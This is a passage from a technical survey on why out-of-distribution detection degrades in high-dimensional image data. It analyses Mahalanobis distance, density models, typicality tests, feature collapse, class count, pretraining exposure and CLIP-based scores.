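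If this condition holds, then for any fixed number of data points and any $\varepsilon > 0$, the farthest point is almost certainly no more than $1 + \varepsilon$ times as far away as the nearest once $d$ is large enough. Independent coordinates with the same well-behaved distribution meet the condition. But the theorem describes a limit, and a real dataset has a fixed dimension, so one has to measure the spread of its distances to know how strong the effect is.

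The effect may not occur in clustered data. Suppose two equally large Gaussian clusters have centres that differ by 1 in every coordinate. Squared distances average $2d$ within a cluster and $3d$ between clusters. Their relative spread never falls below about 0.2, so the condition fails, and in high dimensions a point's nearest neighbours almost always come from its own cluster. This happens because the distance between the centres grows with the dimension. If the centres stayed 8 units apart, the gap between clusters would shrink relative to the distances between points as $d$ grew. Even when clusters are well separated, distances within each one become nearly equal, so a new class that lies inside an existing cluster is still hard to detect.

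Data can also escape if they vary much more in some directions than in others. If the variances along the principal directions are $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$, the squared length of a Gaussian point has relative spread $\sqrt{2/d_{\text{eff}}}$, where

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

For example, if 20 of 3,072 directions have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 0.1, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is about 27. The relative spread is 0.27, about ten times that of 3,072 directions of equal variance.

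Photographs are like this, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Their intrinsic dimension can be lower still, because the images may lie along a curved surface that a few straight directions can't describe. Counting neighbours is one way to estimate it. On an $m$-dimensional surface, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by about $2^m$, so a rise from 10 to 160 suggests four dimensions. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used a refined version of this method in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* and estimated ImageNet's intrinsic dimension at between 26 and 43. Such estimates depend on the number of neighbours used, but they are thousands of times smaller than the input dimension.

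A low intrinsic dimension does not make distances between raw pixels useful for finding new classes, because those distances vary for reasons that have little to do with class. For example, two photographs of the same dog in different light can be farther apart than photographs of a dog and a cat against the same wall.

### How much data does a covariance need?

For $d$ features, the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries, or 2,098,176 for the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50.

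A separate covariance matrix estimated for each ImageNet class can't be inverted without some correction. Each class has about 1,300 training images, and their deviations from the class mean span at most 1,299 directions in the 2,048-dimensional space. The estimated variance is therefore zero in at least 749 directions.

The standard detector avoids this by pooling the deviations from all the class means, which gives about 1.2 million images for one matrix. Random matrix theory gives the cost of estimating that matrix from $n$ Gaussian points when $n$ and $d$ are both large. New ID points have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of about

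$$\frac{d}{1 - d/n}$$

compared with $d$ for the training points. For a shift in the mean, the gap between ID and OOD scores, measured in standard deviations, shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1 - d/n}$. The table applies both formulas to 2,048 features.

| Covariance | Images | Average squared distance, new points relative to training points | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one per class | 5,000 | 1.69 | 77% |
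| CIFAR-10, pooled | 50,000 | 1.04 | 98% |
| ImageNet-1K, one per class | about 1,300 | no inverse | none |
| ImageNet-1K, pooled | about 1.2 million | 1.002 | 99.9% |

Simulations by Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, fit these formulas well. They drew training and test points from the same 2,000-dimensional Gaussian. To stand out from new ID points, an OOD point had to be more than 62 units from the model with 5,000 training points, and more than 50 with 20,000. By the formulas, the average distance of new ID points is about 58 with 5,000 training points and 47 with 20,000, while training points average 45 in both cases.

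In another simulation, Maciejewski and colleagues pooled two classes with 1,000 training points each, again in 2,000 dimensions. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was about 50%, which the formula also predicts, since there is no gap when $d/n = 1$. The local outlier factor's AUROC stayed above 80%. This detector compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, so it needs no covariance matrix.

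Estimation error mattered less when the OOD data were far from the ID data. With 5,000 training points in 2,000 dimensions, a shift of 8 was hard to detect, but a shift of 32 was easy. Estimation error also mattered less when the OOD data had a different correlation structure. When half of the ID features were correlated and the OOD features were not, the statistic that Maciejewski and colleagues used to measure separation rose from 95 to 1,278.

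### Can estimation error explain the ImageNet scores?

On ImageNet, the pooled covariance is estimated from about 586 images per feature. If the features were Gaussian, estimation error would shrink the Mahalanobis detector's gap by about 0.1%, which can't explain its AUROC of 55% on near-OOD images. Errors in the class means can't explain it either, because with 1,300 images per class they add about 1.6 to a squared distance of around 2,048.

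Real features are not Gaussian, and extreme values make a covariance harder to estimate, so this calculation does not completely rule out estimation error. But *Mahalanobis++* greatly improved the detector by scaling feature vectors to length one, with the same number of images and features, so a lack of images was not the main obstacle.

The way the Mahalanobis distance rescales the features is a more likely cause. Features with unequal variances can have a small effective dimension, but the rescaling gives every direction equal weight, which raises the effective dimension back to 2,048. A direction in which the training features barely vary then counts as much as one that separates dogs from trucks.

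An experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, supports this explanation. They fitted Gaussians to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, with one mean per class, and moved the covariance step by step towards the identity matrix, which does no rescaling. At each step, the model fitted the ID data worse but OOD detection improved. Moving a covariance towards the identity is also a standard way to reduce estimation error, but that probably doesn't explain the improvement, because with 1.2 million images there should be little estimation error.

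Li and colleagues also measured how much irrelevant directions worsen detection. For four ImageNet networks, they kept only the 32 to 256 principal components that worked best for a given OOD dataset, which raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. The shift formula shows how this can happen. A shift of 8 gives an AUROC of 76% in 2,048 dimensions, but more than 99% if the whole shift lies in 64 dimensions and the detector uses only those.

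A user can't get this improvement, because choosing the components required the OOD images. The best components for one OOD dataset also made detection worse on others. For one vision transformer, the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD, a set of near-OOD photographs, lowered AUROC on Textures and iNaturalist.

### How OOD data can have a higher density

Density models avoid the choice of a distance, but high dimension affects them as well. Suppose a model has learned the ID distribution perfectly, a standard Gaussian, and the OOD data come from a Gaussian with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5. The model's log-density is

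$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{2}$$

The squared length averages $d$ for ID points and $0.25d$ for OOD points. OOD points therefore score $0.375d$ nats (the unit of natural logarithms) higher on average, while the scores of ID points have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}$.

| Dimension | Average OOD advantage (nats) | Spread of ID scores (nats) | AUROC of low density as an OOD score |
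|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 20% |
| 784 | 294 | 20 | 0% |
| 3,072 | 1,152 | 39 | 0% |

The detector ranks the pairs in the wrong order even in two dimensions, but the two groups overlap, so a plot would not look alarming. In 3,072 dimensions it ranks almost every pair in the wrong order.

Yet the model would never generate a point that looked like the OOD data. The OOD points have a length of about 28, and the ID points about 55, give or take 1. The density is highest at the centre, but the region around it has almost no volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by $2^{3072}$, which far outweighs the higher density.

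Real density models behave similarly. The model trained on CIFAR-10, for example, gave higher densities to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in Glow models trained on images of clothes, which averaged 2.958 bits per dimension on clothes and 1.833 on digits (fewer bits mean higher density). A model trained on ImageNet gave higher densities to SVHN than to ImageNet images and, by a smaller margin, to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Images of a single flat colour had the highest density. Neither stopping training early nor averaging five models removed the effect.

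Their explanation resembles the Gaussian example. If two datasets have the same mean, a second-order approximation gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left[H\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right]$$

where $\Sigma_{p^*}$ and $\Sigma_q$ are the covariances of the ID and OOD pixels, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's log-density at the mean. For a simplified Glow, the part of $H$ that matters is negative whatever the weights, so the dataset with less variance gets the higher density. SVHN has less variance than CIFAR-10 in all three colour channels. Nalisnick and colleagues describe it as sitting "inside of" CIFAR-10. As this predicts, they could raise an image's density just by making it greyer.

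### Typical sets

The Gaussian example suggests an easy remedy, which is to flag inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. The remaining points, whose log-density is close to the average, make up the distribution's typical set. For a Gaussian in many dimensions, this set is a thin shell that contains nearly all the data but not the centre.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this idea into a test for a batch of $M$ inputs:

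$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p_\theta(x_m) \;-\; \hat H \,\right|$$

Here $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p_\theta$ over the training images. The test flags a batch if its $\hat\epsilon$ is larger than that of nearly all random batches of validation images.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. But it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. With Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, it failed completely on CIFAR images, whose average density was closer to the training average than that of new portraits.

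Larger batches help because averaging cancels out differences between images, but a user normally has to judge one image at a time. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, object that inputs rarely arrive in batches that are either all ID or all OOD.

The test needs batches for real images, but a single point is enough in the Gaussian example, where the OOD advantage is 29 times the spread of the ID scores. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about 2,300 nats, twice as large as in the example, yet the test missed most pairs of images. The log-densities of individual CIFAR-10 images must therefore vary by far more than the example's 39 nats, so their typical set is not a thin shell and many OOD images can fall inside it.

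*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) presents a more general typicality test, which did well on the usual benchmarks. It concludes that the failure of plain density does not prove that the models are badly fitted. The next round of papers mainly debated this point.

### Are the models simply wrong?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that a model of CIFAR-10 is wrong if it gives a high density to an image of a house number. No one would expect to draw such an image from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with unlimited draws, so its true density should be zero.

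Typical-set explanations must instead assume that the ID and OOD distributions overlap, as the two Gaussians do. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that no detector can be perfect in that case, but the unavoidable error can be tiny, which weakens this objection. The two Gaussians overlap everywhere, yet in 3,072 dimensions a test based on vector length would almost never confuse them.

They also point out that when the ID and OOD distributions overlap, a wrong model can detect OOD data better than a perfect one. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, the ID data have mean 0, the OOD data have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The correct density gives an AUROC of about 86%, because it is also low for large negative values. A Gaussian model with its mean far to the left of both groups describes the ID data terribly, but its AUROC is 92% because it ranks inputs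 only by how far right they are.

High dimension makes the estimation-error explanation more plausible, because a very small error is enough. Suppose the true ID density is practically zero where the OOD data lie, and a model mixes the two distributions by mistake:

$$p_\theta(x) = (1 - \varepsilon)\,p(x) + \varepsilon\,q(x)$$

Let $p$ be the standard Gaussian again, and let $q$ be a Gaussian far away with a standard deviation of 0.5. In 3,072 dimensions, the log-density of $q$ at a typical OOD point is $d \log 2$, or 2,129 nats, higher than the log-density of $p$ at a typical ID point, because $q$ is more concentrated. Even if $\varepsilon$ is only $e^{-1000}$, the OOD points score 1,129 nats higher than the ID points. The model would never generate one of these OOD points, and the mistake could not be detected with any amount of ID data, because the average log-density of the ID data changes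 by only about $e^{-1000}$.

This example also shows why a region can have high density but negligible probability, whether or not the model is right. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) use a similar observation in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. Simple images vary in few directions, so a model can place a very high density around them in a region with almost no volume. For each input, they estimate the trained model's local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the model's samples would vary near that input. Their detector flags inputs with high density but low local dimension, because these lie in regions of negligible probability. The method needs no batches or OOD data, but it relies on a good estimate of the local dimension.

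### Learning pixels instead of objects

Estimation error alone does not explain why the errors favour house numbers over other unfamiliar images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that the training data do not determine this. For any density model and any finite set of OOD images, another density matches the model on every training image and is arbitrarily high on the OOD images. Both have the same training loss, so the design of the network determines which one training produces.

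They studied normalizing flows, the family of models that includes Glow. A flow transforms an image $x$ step by step into a vector $z$ that should follow a standard Gaussian. Each step splits the values into two parts, leaves $x_{\text{id}}$ unchanged and transforms the other part:

$$y = \left(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\right) \odot e^{s(x_{\text{id}})}$$

The networks $s$ and $t$ take only $x_{\text{id}}$ as input. The log-density is the Gaussian log-density of $z$ plus the sum of the values of $s$. Large values of $s$ raise that sum, but they also magnify whatever remains of $x_{\text{change}}$ after $t$ is added, which makes $z$ larger and lowers its Gaussian density. An image therefore gets a high density if $-t$ accurately predicts the pixels in $x_{\text{change}}$ from those in $x_{\text{id}}$.

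Predicting a pixel from its neighbours requires no knowledge of the object. A flow trained on pictures of clothes could fill in the pixels of handwritten digits almost perfectly. Smooth images are the easiest to predict this way, which fits the high densities of images of house numbers and flat colours.

Kirichenko and colleagues then made this shortcut harder to use by forcing the information in $s$ and $t$ through a narrow layer. With this change, a flow trained on clothes gave clothes a higher density than digits. The change helped less with CelebA, where house numbers still had a slightly higher density. A flow could also separate two datasets easily when it was explicitly trained to lower the density of one of them, so the failure was not due to a lack of capacity.

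Their test on learned features is the best evidence that input dimension is not the sole cause. They replaced each 3,072-value image with 1,792 features from an EfficientNet, a network trained to classify ImageNet, and trained the flows on those features. ID data then had the higher average density in every pair they tried. With CelebA or SVHN as ID, AUROC was close to 100%. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, it was only 73%, but no longer below 50%. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so the drop in dimension is unlikely to explain such a change. However, the features also contain information from ImageNet's labels, which a flow trained on pixels does not have.

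More accurate density models have not solved the problem. Li and colleagues trained flows of different sizes on CelebA and found that those that assigned higher density to new portraits were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. A diffusion transformer, a much newer type of image generator, also failed when they used its training loss as the score. Estimation error could still explain these results, since a model can improve on ID images and still have errors elsewhere. But the results make it unlikely that better training on the same images will be enough.

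### Density depends on the choice of units

A perfect density model would still have another problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, point out that an input is only one of many possible descriptions of the same object. An image stored with a different brightness scale contains the same information, so a sound detector should give the same answer. Density does not have this property. If $y = f(x)$ is an invertible change of description,

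$$p_Y(y) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

Suppose a pixel's brightness $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2x$. A bright value of 0.9 has density 1.8 and a dark value of 0.1 has density 0.2, so the dark pixel looks more unusual. If we store $y = x^4$ instead, the density becomes $1/(2x^2)$, which is about 0.6 for the bright pixel and 50 for the dark one. The bright pixel now looks more unusual, even though $x$ and $y$ can each be computed from the other.

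In high dimensions, small per-coordinate changes in density add up. If the new scale raises the density by 1% per coordinate for some images and not for others, the difference in log-density over 3,072 coordinates is about 31 nats, nearly as large as the entire spread of ID scores in the Gaussian example.

A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because the determinant appears in both and cancels. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that such ratios are therefore a principled way to detect OOD data rather than a patch. One version divides the image's density by its density under a second model trained on image backgrounds, and another corrects for how simple the image is.

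The catch is that a ratio requires an assumption about the OOD data. In the Gaussian example, the log-ratio between an OOD distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the ID distribution is

$$\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = d \log 2 - 1.5\,\lVert x \rVert^2$$

The log-likelihood ratio of the expected OOD density to the ID density averages $+0.32d$ on the expected OOD data and $-0.81d$ on ID data, so it separates them almost perfectly in high dimensions. If the OOD data instead have a standard deviation of 2, the ratio averages $-5.3d$ on them, so they score as more typical of ID data than the ID data themselves.

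Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that for practically any single score there are OOD distributions on which it does no better than guessing, even if the score uses the true ID density. This is because a score reduces each input to one number, and a different distribution of inputs can produce the same distribution of numbers. For example, if the score is density, an OOD distribution could repeatedly draw just a few images from a set that is equally likely under the ID distribution, and their densities would look normal.

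### How a network can hide OOD inputs among ID features

Learned features helped the flows of Kirichenko and colleagues, but features can also erase the difference between ID and OOD inputs. A linear layer that turns 3,072 values into 512 features discards at least 2,560 independent directions. If $W$ is its weight matrix and $Wv = 0$, the images $x$ and $x + v$ have identical features, so neither later layers nor a detector that uses only the features can tell them apart. Nonlinear networks also lose information, but in more complicated ways.

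Training a classifier does not require the network to keep information that doesn't help separate the training classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and then tested it on dogs. The features that separate cats from vehicles fit dogs just as well, so cats and dogs overlapped heavily in feature space. This overlap of ID and OOD features is called feature collapse. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as OOD with an AUROC of 53.7%.

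Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, give an example from uncertainty estimation. Evidential methods train one network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities, in place of an ensemble. One of them, PostNet, computes a small feature vector $z$ and fits a density to each class in feature space. It then gives class $c$ a strength of

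$$\alpha_c(x) = 1 + N_c\,p(z \mid c)$$

where $N_c$ is the number of training examples in the class. Far from the training features the densities are close to zero, so every class has a strength of 1 and the uncertainty is high.

Shen and colleagues trained PostNet with only two features so they could plot the result. The density model worked as intended, assigning low uncertainty around the ID features and high uncertainty elsewhere. But the network mapped the OOD images to the same region as the ID images, so they received low uncertainty too.

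They present the example as evidence that density estimation is difficult in high dimensions. It seems to be better evidence for feature collapse, since a density in two dimensions is easy to estimate and the plot shows that the estimate was good. The network lost the information earlier, when it reduced thousands of pixel values to two numbers.

Using only two features is also an extreme case. In its main experiments, PostNet used six features for CIFAR-10 and reached an AUROC of 94% to 96% on SVHN, depending on the measure of uncertainty, and 86% to 87% on Tiny ImageNet. Features can therefore overlap badly in one setting and work well in another.

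To measure how much ImageNet features overlap, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features, though an ordinary detector would have no OOD features to train on, and tested it on new images. With ImageNet-OOD as the OOD dataset, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of 100%, even on features from a very large DINOv2 network. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong because a nonlinear rule might separate features that a linear one can't. But the result does show that using a much larger network did not remove the overlap for a linear classifier.

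Adding features to a network can reduce feature collapse but worsen the problems with distances and covariances. The extra features can keep more of the information that distinguishes new classes, but they also add directions that contribute only noise for any particular OOD dataset.

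## Is high dimension the real cause of the drop?

Moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1K changes the input dimension, but also the classes, the variety of the photographs, the OOD images and usually the network. Several experiments keep the image size fixed and change one of these other factors, which shows how much of the drop could happen without an increase in dimension.

### The number of classes

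In *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, an earlier version of their OD-test paper, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) compared detectors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They had 40,000 training images from each dataset, and every image had 3,072 values. All the methods except nearest neighbours were significantly less accurate on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 was about as hard as the datasets with larger images. They concluded that the number of classes, which they use as a proxy for the diversity of the data, mattered more than input dimension.

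The comparison is imperfect because a network learns each CIFAR-100 class from 400 training images, compared with 4,000 for each CIFAR-10 class.

Their nearest-neighbour method was more accurate on STL-10 than on TinyImageNet, even though STL-10 has a higher input dimension (27,648 values per image compared with 12,288) and fewer training images (5,000 compared with 100,000). The number of classes, 10 in STL-10 and 200 in TinyImageNet, can't directly affect this method because it compares raw pixels and never uses the class labels. Shafaei and colleagues suggest that TinyImageNet's pictures are more diverse, which would also explain why the method's accuracy hardly changed between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much alike.

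Huang and Li ran a better-controlled test with ImageNet photographs of 480 × 480 pixels. They picked between 50 and 1,000 classes at random, trained on 700 images from each, and tested the maximum softmax probability on their four OOD sets. With ID as the positive class, average FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000. Their feature extractor had already been trained on all of ImageNet-1K, and in their main experiments they retrained only its last layer, so the features were probably the same for 50 classes as for 1,000.

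In this test, the total number of training images grew with the number of classes. Huang and Li repeated it with the total fixed at 35,000, which left only 35 images per class when there were 1,000 classes. FPR95 on Places rose from 14.45% to 88.02%. On iNaturalist it rose by 57 points, compared with 42 points when every class kept its 700 images. Having fewer images per class made detection worse, but most of the rise occurred even without that reduction.

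A simple model shows why adding classes can make OOD detection worse even if the images stay the same. Suppose the logits of an OOD image are $K$ independent draws from a standard Gaussian. An ID image is the same, except that the logit of its correct class is 4 higher on average. The detector scores each image by its maximum logit. With 10 classes, the largest logit of an OOD image averages 1.5, and AUROC is about 99%. With 1,000 classes, it averages 3.2 and AUROC falls to about 85%, because each extra class gives an OOD image another chance at a high logit. Real logits are not independent, since similar classes tend to get similar logits, so the effect should be smaller than in this model.

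How much the extra classes worsen detection also depends on the score. Huang and Li's method, MOS, sorts the 1,000 classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts. Each group has its own softmax with an extra option, "others", for images that belong elsewhere. The score is the lowest "others" probability across the groups, which should be high only if an image fits none of them. When the number of classes increased from 50 to 1,000, the FPR95 of MOS on iNaturalist rose by less than 5 points, while that of the maximum softmax probability rose from 21.02% to 63.36%.

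With all 1,000 classes, MOS had an average FPR95 of 39.97% over the four OOD sets. Huang and Li report that this rose to 68.27% when the classes were split into eight random groups, and to 81.42% with 789 small groups. The images and the number of classes were the same each time, so a large part of the drop in performance comes from how a detector uses the classes.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD images for the same classes

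Another way to hold the dimension fixed is to keep the ID data and change only the OOD images. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) reports that, with CIFAR-100 as ID, several existing detectors had an AUROC close to 99% on SVHN house numbers, but the best result on CIFAR-10 was about 85%. Images in all three datasets have 3,072 values. CIFAR-10's cars and cats resemble CIFAR-100's vehicles and mammals much more than house numbers do.

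The gap grows when the OOD images are even closer to the training classes. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on a new set of near-OOD images. AUROC was consistently lower on these than on SVHN or CIFAR-100, for both softmax scores and the Mahalanobis distance.

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) has results that let us compare the effects of closeness and the number of classes. It uses one unchanged CLIP model for all the ID datasets. The table shows the FPR95 of MCM, a softmax score for CLIP, with ID as the positive class.

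| OOD images | ImageNet-1K as ID (%) | ImageNet-200 as ID (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 88.7 | 61.1 |
| NINCO (near) | 79.9 | 53.3 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 43.7 | 18.7 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 31.9 | 6.0 |

The network and the input dimension are the same in all these comparisons. Reducing the number of classes from 1,000 to 200 lowers FPR95 by 25 to 28 points in every row. Switching from the near-OOD sets to the far-OOD sets lowers the average FPR95 by 46 points with 1,000 classes and by 45 with 200.

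Each difference reflects more than one factor. The 200 classes are easier to tell apart. CLIP names the right one 92% of the time, compared with 67% for all 1,000. OpenOOD also sorted its ImageNet test sets into near and far by difficulty, which guarantees some gap between them. There is also a gap for CIFAR-10, where the test sets are sorted by content. The same detector accepted 36% of CIFAR-100 images and 2% of house-number images.

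A dataset that people consider far from the ID data can be harder for a detector to reject than one they consider near. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the detector accepted 98% of the scenes from Places, a far-OOD set, but 89% of the images from CIFAR-10, a near-OOD set.

### Better features for the same task

If high dimension caused the errors on CIFAR-100, they should remain when the features improve but the images stay the same. Fort and colleagues tested this with networks that others had pretrained on ImageNet-21K. They trained each one further on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, BiT is a family of ResNets, and MLP-Mixer is a network that uses neither convolution nor attention. The last two rows come from a separate check on the role of labels in pretraining.

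| Network | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | AUROC, Mahalanobis (%) | AUROC, maximum softmax (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, 50 layers | 87.01 | 81.71 | 81.15 |
| BiT, 101 layers, three times as wide | 91.55 | 90.10 | 83.69 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.40 | 95.31 | 90.22 |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.95 | 95.53 | 91.89 |
| ResNet-50 combined with ViT-B/16 | 91.71 | 96.23 | 92.08 |
| ViT-B/16, further training stopped early | 88.71 | 93.05 | 88.82 |
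| ViT-B/16, pretrained without labels | 88.95 | 88.78 | 81.25 |

The best network raised AUROC from the previous record of about 85% to 96%, using the same pictures and classes and a detector from 2018. Fort and colleagues also tried the task themselves and estimated their own AUROC at 96%, but their version was easier because they had to remember only the ten CIFAR-10 classes instead of the hundred in CIFAR-100.

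Having many classes also lowered AUROC less when the features were better. For the 50-layer BiT, AUROC was 95.52% with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, 14 points higher than with the roles reversed, but for the combined network the difference was only 2 points. The gap between near-OOD and far-OOD images also shrank, since AUROC was around 98% or higher on SVHN and Textures.

Classification accuracy does not reliably predict which features are good for detection. The larger BiT is slightly more accurate than ViT-B/16, but its AUROC with the Mahalanobis distance is 5 points lower. In OD-test, several detectors worked better with VGG, an older type of network, than with ResNet, although ResNet was the better classifier on average.

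### Had the networks already seen the "unknown" classes?

ImageNet-21K contains many pictures of cars, cats and ships, so the networks in the table had learned about the CIFAR-10 classes before anyone tested whether they could detect those classes as unknown. The 96% is therefore weaker evidence of how well they detect objects they have never seen.

Earlier exposure is not enough by itself. The 50-layer BiT learned from the same 21,000 or so classes but still scored below the earlier record of 85%. The network pretrained without labels beat that record, but only with the Mahalanobis distance. At almost equal accuracy, pretraining with labels raised the score by about 4 points with the Mahalanobis distance and 8 with the maximum softmax probability. Pretraining without labels doesn't rule out exposure, because unlabelled pictures can show the same objects.

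Li and colleagues found a clearer sign of exposure when they compared 54 networks, using ImageNet-1K as ID data and ImageNet-OOD as OOD data. For weaker networks, AUROC rose roughly in line with classification accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K had clearly higher AUROC than the others, even though they classified ImageNet hardly any better. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K. The best networks on SSB-hard, whose images also come from ImageNet-21K, show a similar pattern.

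Better features can also help when pretraining did not include the OOD dataset's classes. Huang and Li compared five BiT networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, and used OOD classes that do not occur in it. With the maximum softmax probability as the OOD score, FPR95 on iNaturalist fell from 68.5% for the smallest network to 49.7% for the largest. It fell by 7 to 10 percentage points on the other three OOD datasets.

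DNA sequences provide another test. Fort and colleagues trained models to recognise ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011. The OOD test sequences came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. A convolutional network reached an AUROC of about 65%. A transformer that first learned to fill in missing letters in unlabelled DNA reached 77.49% using the Mahalanobis distance.

The unlabelled DNA included 60 unknown classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 but none of the classes in the OOD test, so exposure to the test classes can't explain the gain. However, the type of network changed together with the pretraining, so the experiment does not show how much pretraining contributed.

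The DNA result also counts against dimension as the main cause. Each sequence has 250 letters, or 1,000 input values if each letter takes four. The DNA data has ten ID classes, the same as CIFAR-10, and about a third of its input dimension, but detection is much worse.

Whether exposure makes a test unfair depends on the intended use. A photo classifier built on a pretrained network will mostly receive photos of everyday objects that also appear in the pretraining data, even if they are not among the classifier's classes. A laboratory looking for unknown bacteria needs a test with classes that were absent from all the training data.

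### The kind of data

Researchers can change CLIP's ID data without retraining the model, because its classes are a list of names. De la Jara and colleagues used this to compare seven detectors on seventeen ID datasets. CLIP takes every picture at 224 × 224 pixels, so the input dimension, the feature dimension and the network stay the same across all seventeen.

For the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit and energy, the logits are the similarities between the image and the class names. The other four detectors are:

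- MCM, the softmax score at a higher temperature
- GL-MCM, which adds the best match from any part of the image
- the Mahalanobis distance, fitted to ID images with the model's own predicted labels
- NegLabel, which adds names of things outside the ID classes from WordNet, a large database of English words

The table shows FPR95 in percent, averaged over the OOD sets, for eight of the seventeen datasets. CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species, EuroSAT contains satellite images, Quickdraw contains simple drawings, and Infograph contains infographics.

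| ID dataset | Max. softmax | Max. logit | Energy | MCM | GL-MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 68 | 75 | 97 | 61 | 51 | 96 | 47 |
| ImageNet-200 | 36 | 47 | 95 | 34 | 27 | 84 | 32 |
| CUB-200 | 77 | 2 | 21 | 23 | 47 | 2 | 2 |
| EuroSAT | 98 | 61 | 22 | 98 | 88 | 0 | 38 |
| Quickdraw | 97 | 40 | 16 | 97 | 96 | 0 | 45 |
| Infograph | 90 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 86 | 81 | 49 |
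| MNIST | 35 | 24 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87 | 65 | 78 | 83 | 68 | 39 | 89 |

Every detector has an FPR95 of at least 89% on some dataset, including NegLabel, whose worst result is the lowest. The Mahalanobis distance's FPR95 goes from 0% on satellite images to 96% on ImageNet-1K, although the dimension is the same. The number of classes can't explain all of this variation either. CUB-200 and ImageNet-200 both have 200 classes, but the maximum logit accepts 2% of OOD images with one and 47% with the other.

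Some of the low values probably overstate how well a detector finds new classes. All the datasets except CIFAR and MNIST share the same pool of OOD photographs, which a detector can separate from drawings or satellite images by style alone. De la Jara and colleagues also did not remove OOD photographs that show an ID class, so they call these tests stress tests rather than strict tests of novelty.

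They explain the changes in ranking by two properties of the similarities $\ell_1(x), \dots, \ell_K(x)$ between an image and the $K$ class names:

$$\text{level}(x) = \max_c \ell_c(x), \qquad \text{sharpness}(x) = \max_c \ell_c(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \ell_c(x)$$

Level is an image's similarity to the class name that fits it best, and sharpness is how far that similarity exceeds the average over all the names. Suppose a model has three classes, and image A has similarities of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28, while image B has 0.22, 0.12 and 0.11. Image A has the higher level (0.30 compared with 0.22), but image B has the higher sharpness (0.07 compared with 0.01). A detector that uses level would therefore flag B before A, and one that uses sharpness would flag A before B.

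MCM measures almost nothing but sharpness. Adding the same amount to every similarity leaves a softmax unchanged, and at a high temperature $T$ the largest probability is approximately

$$\max_c p(c \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{\text{sharpness}(x)}{K\,T}$$

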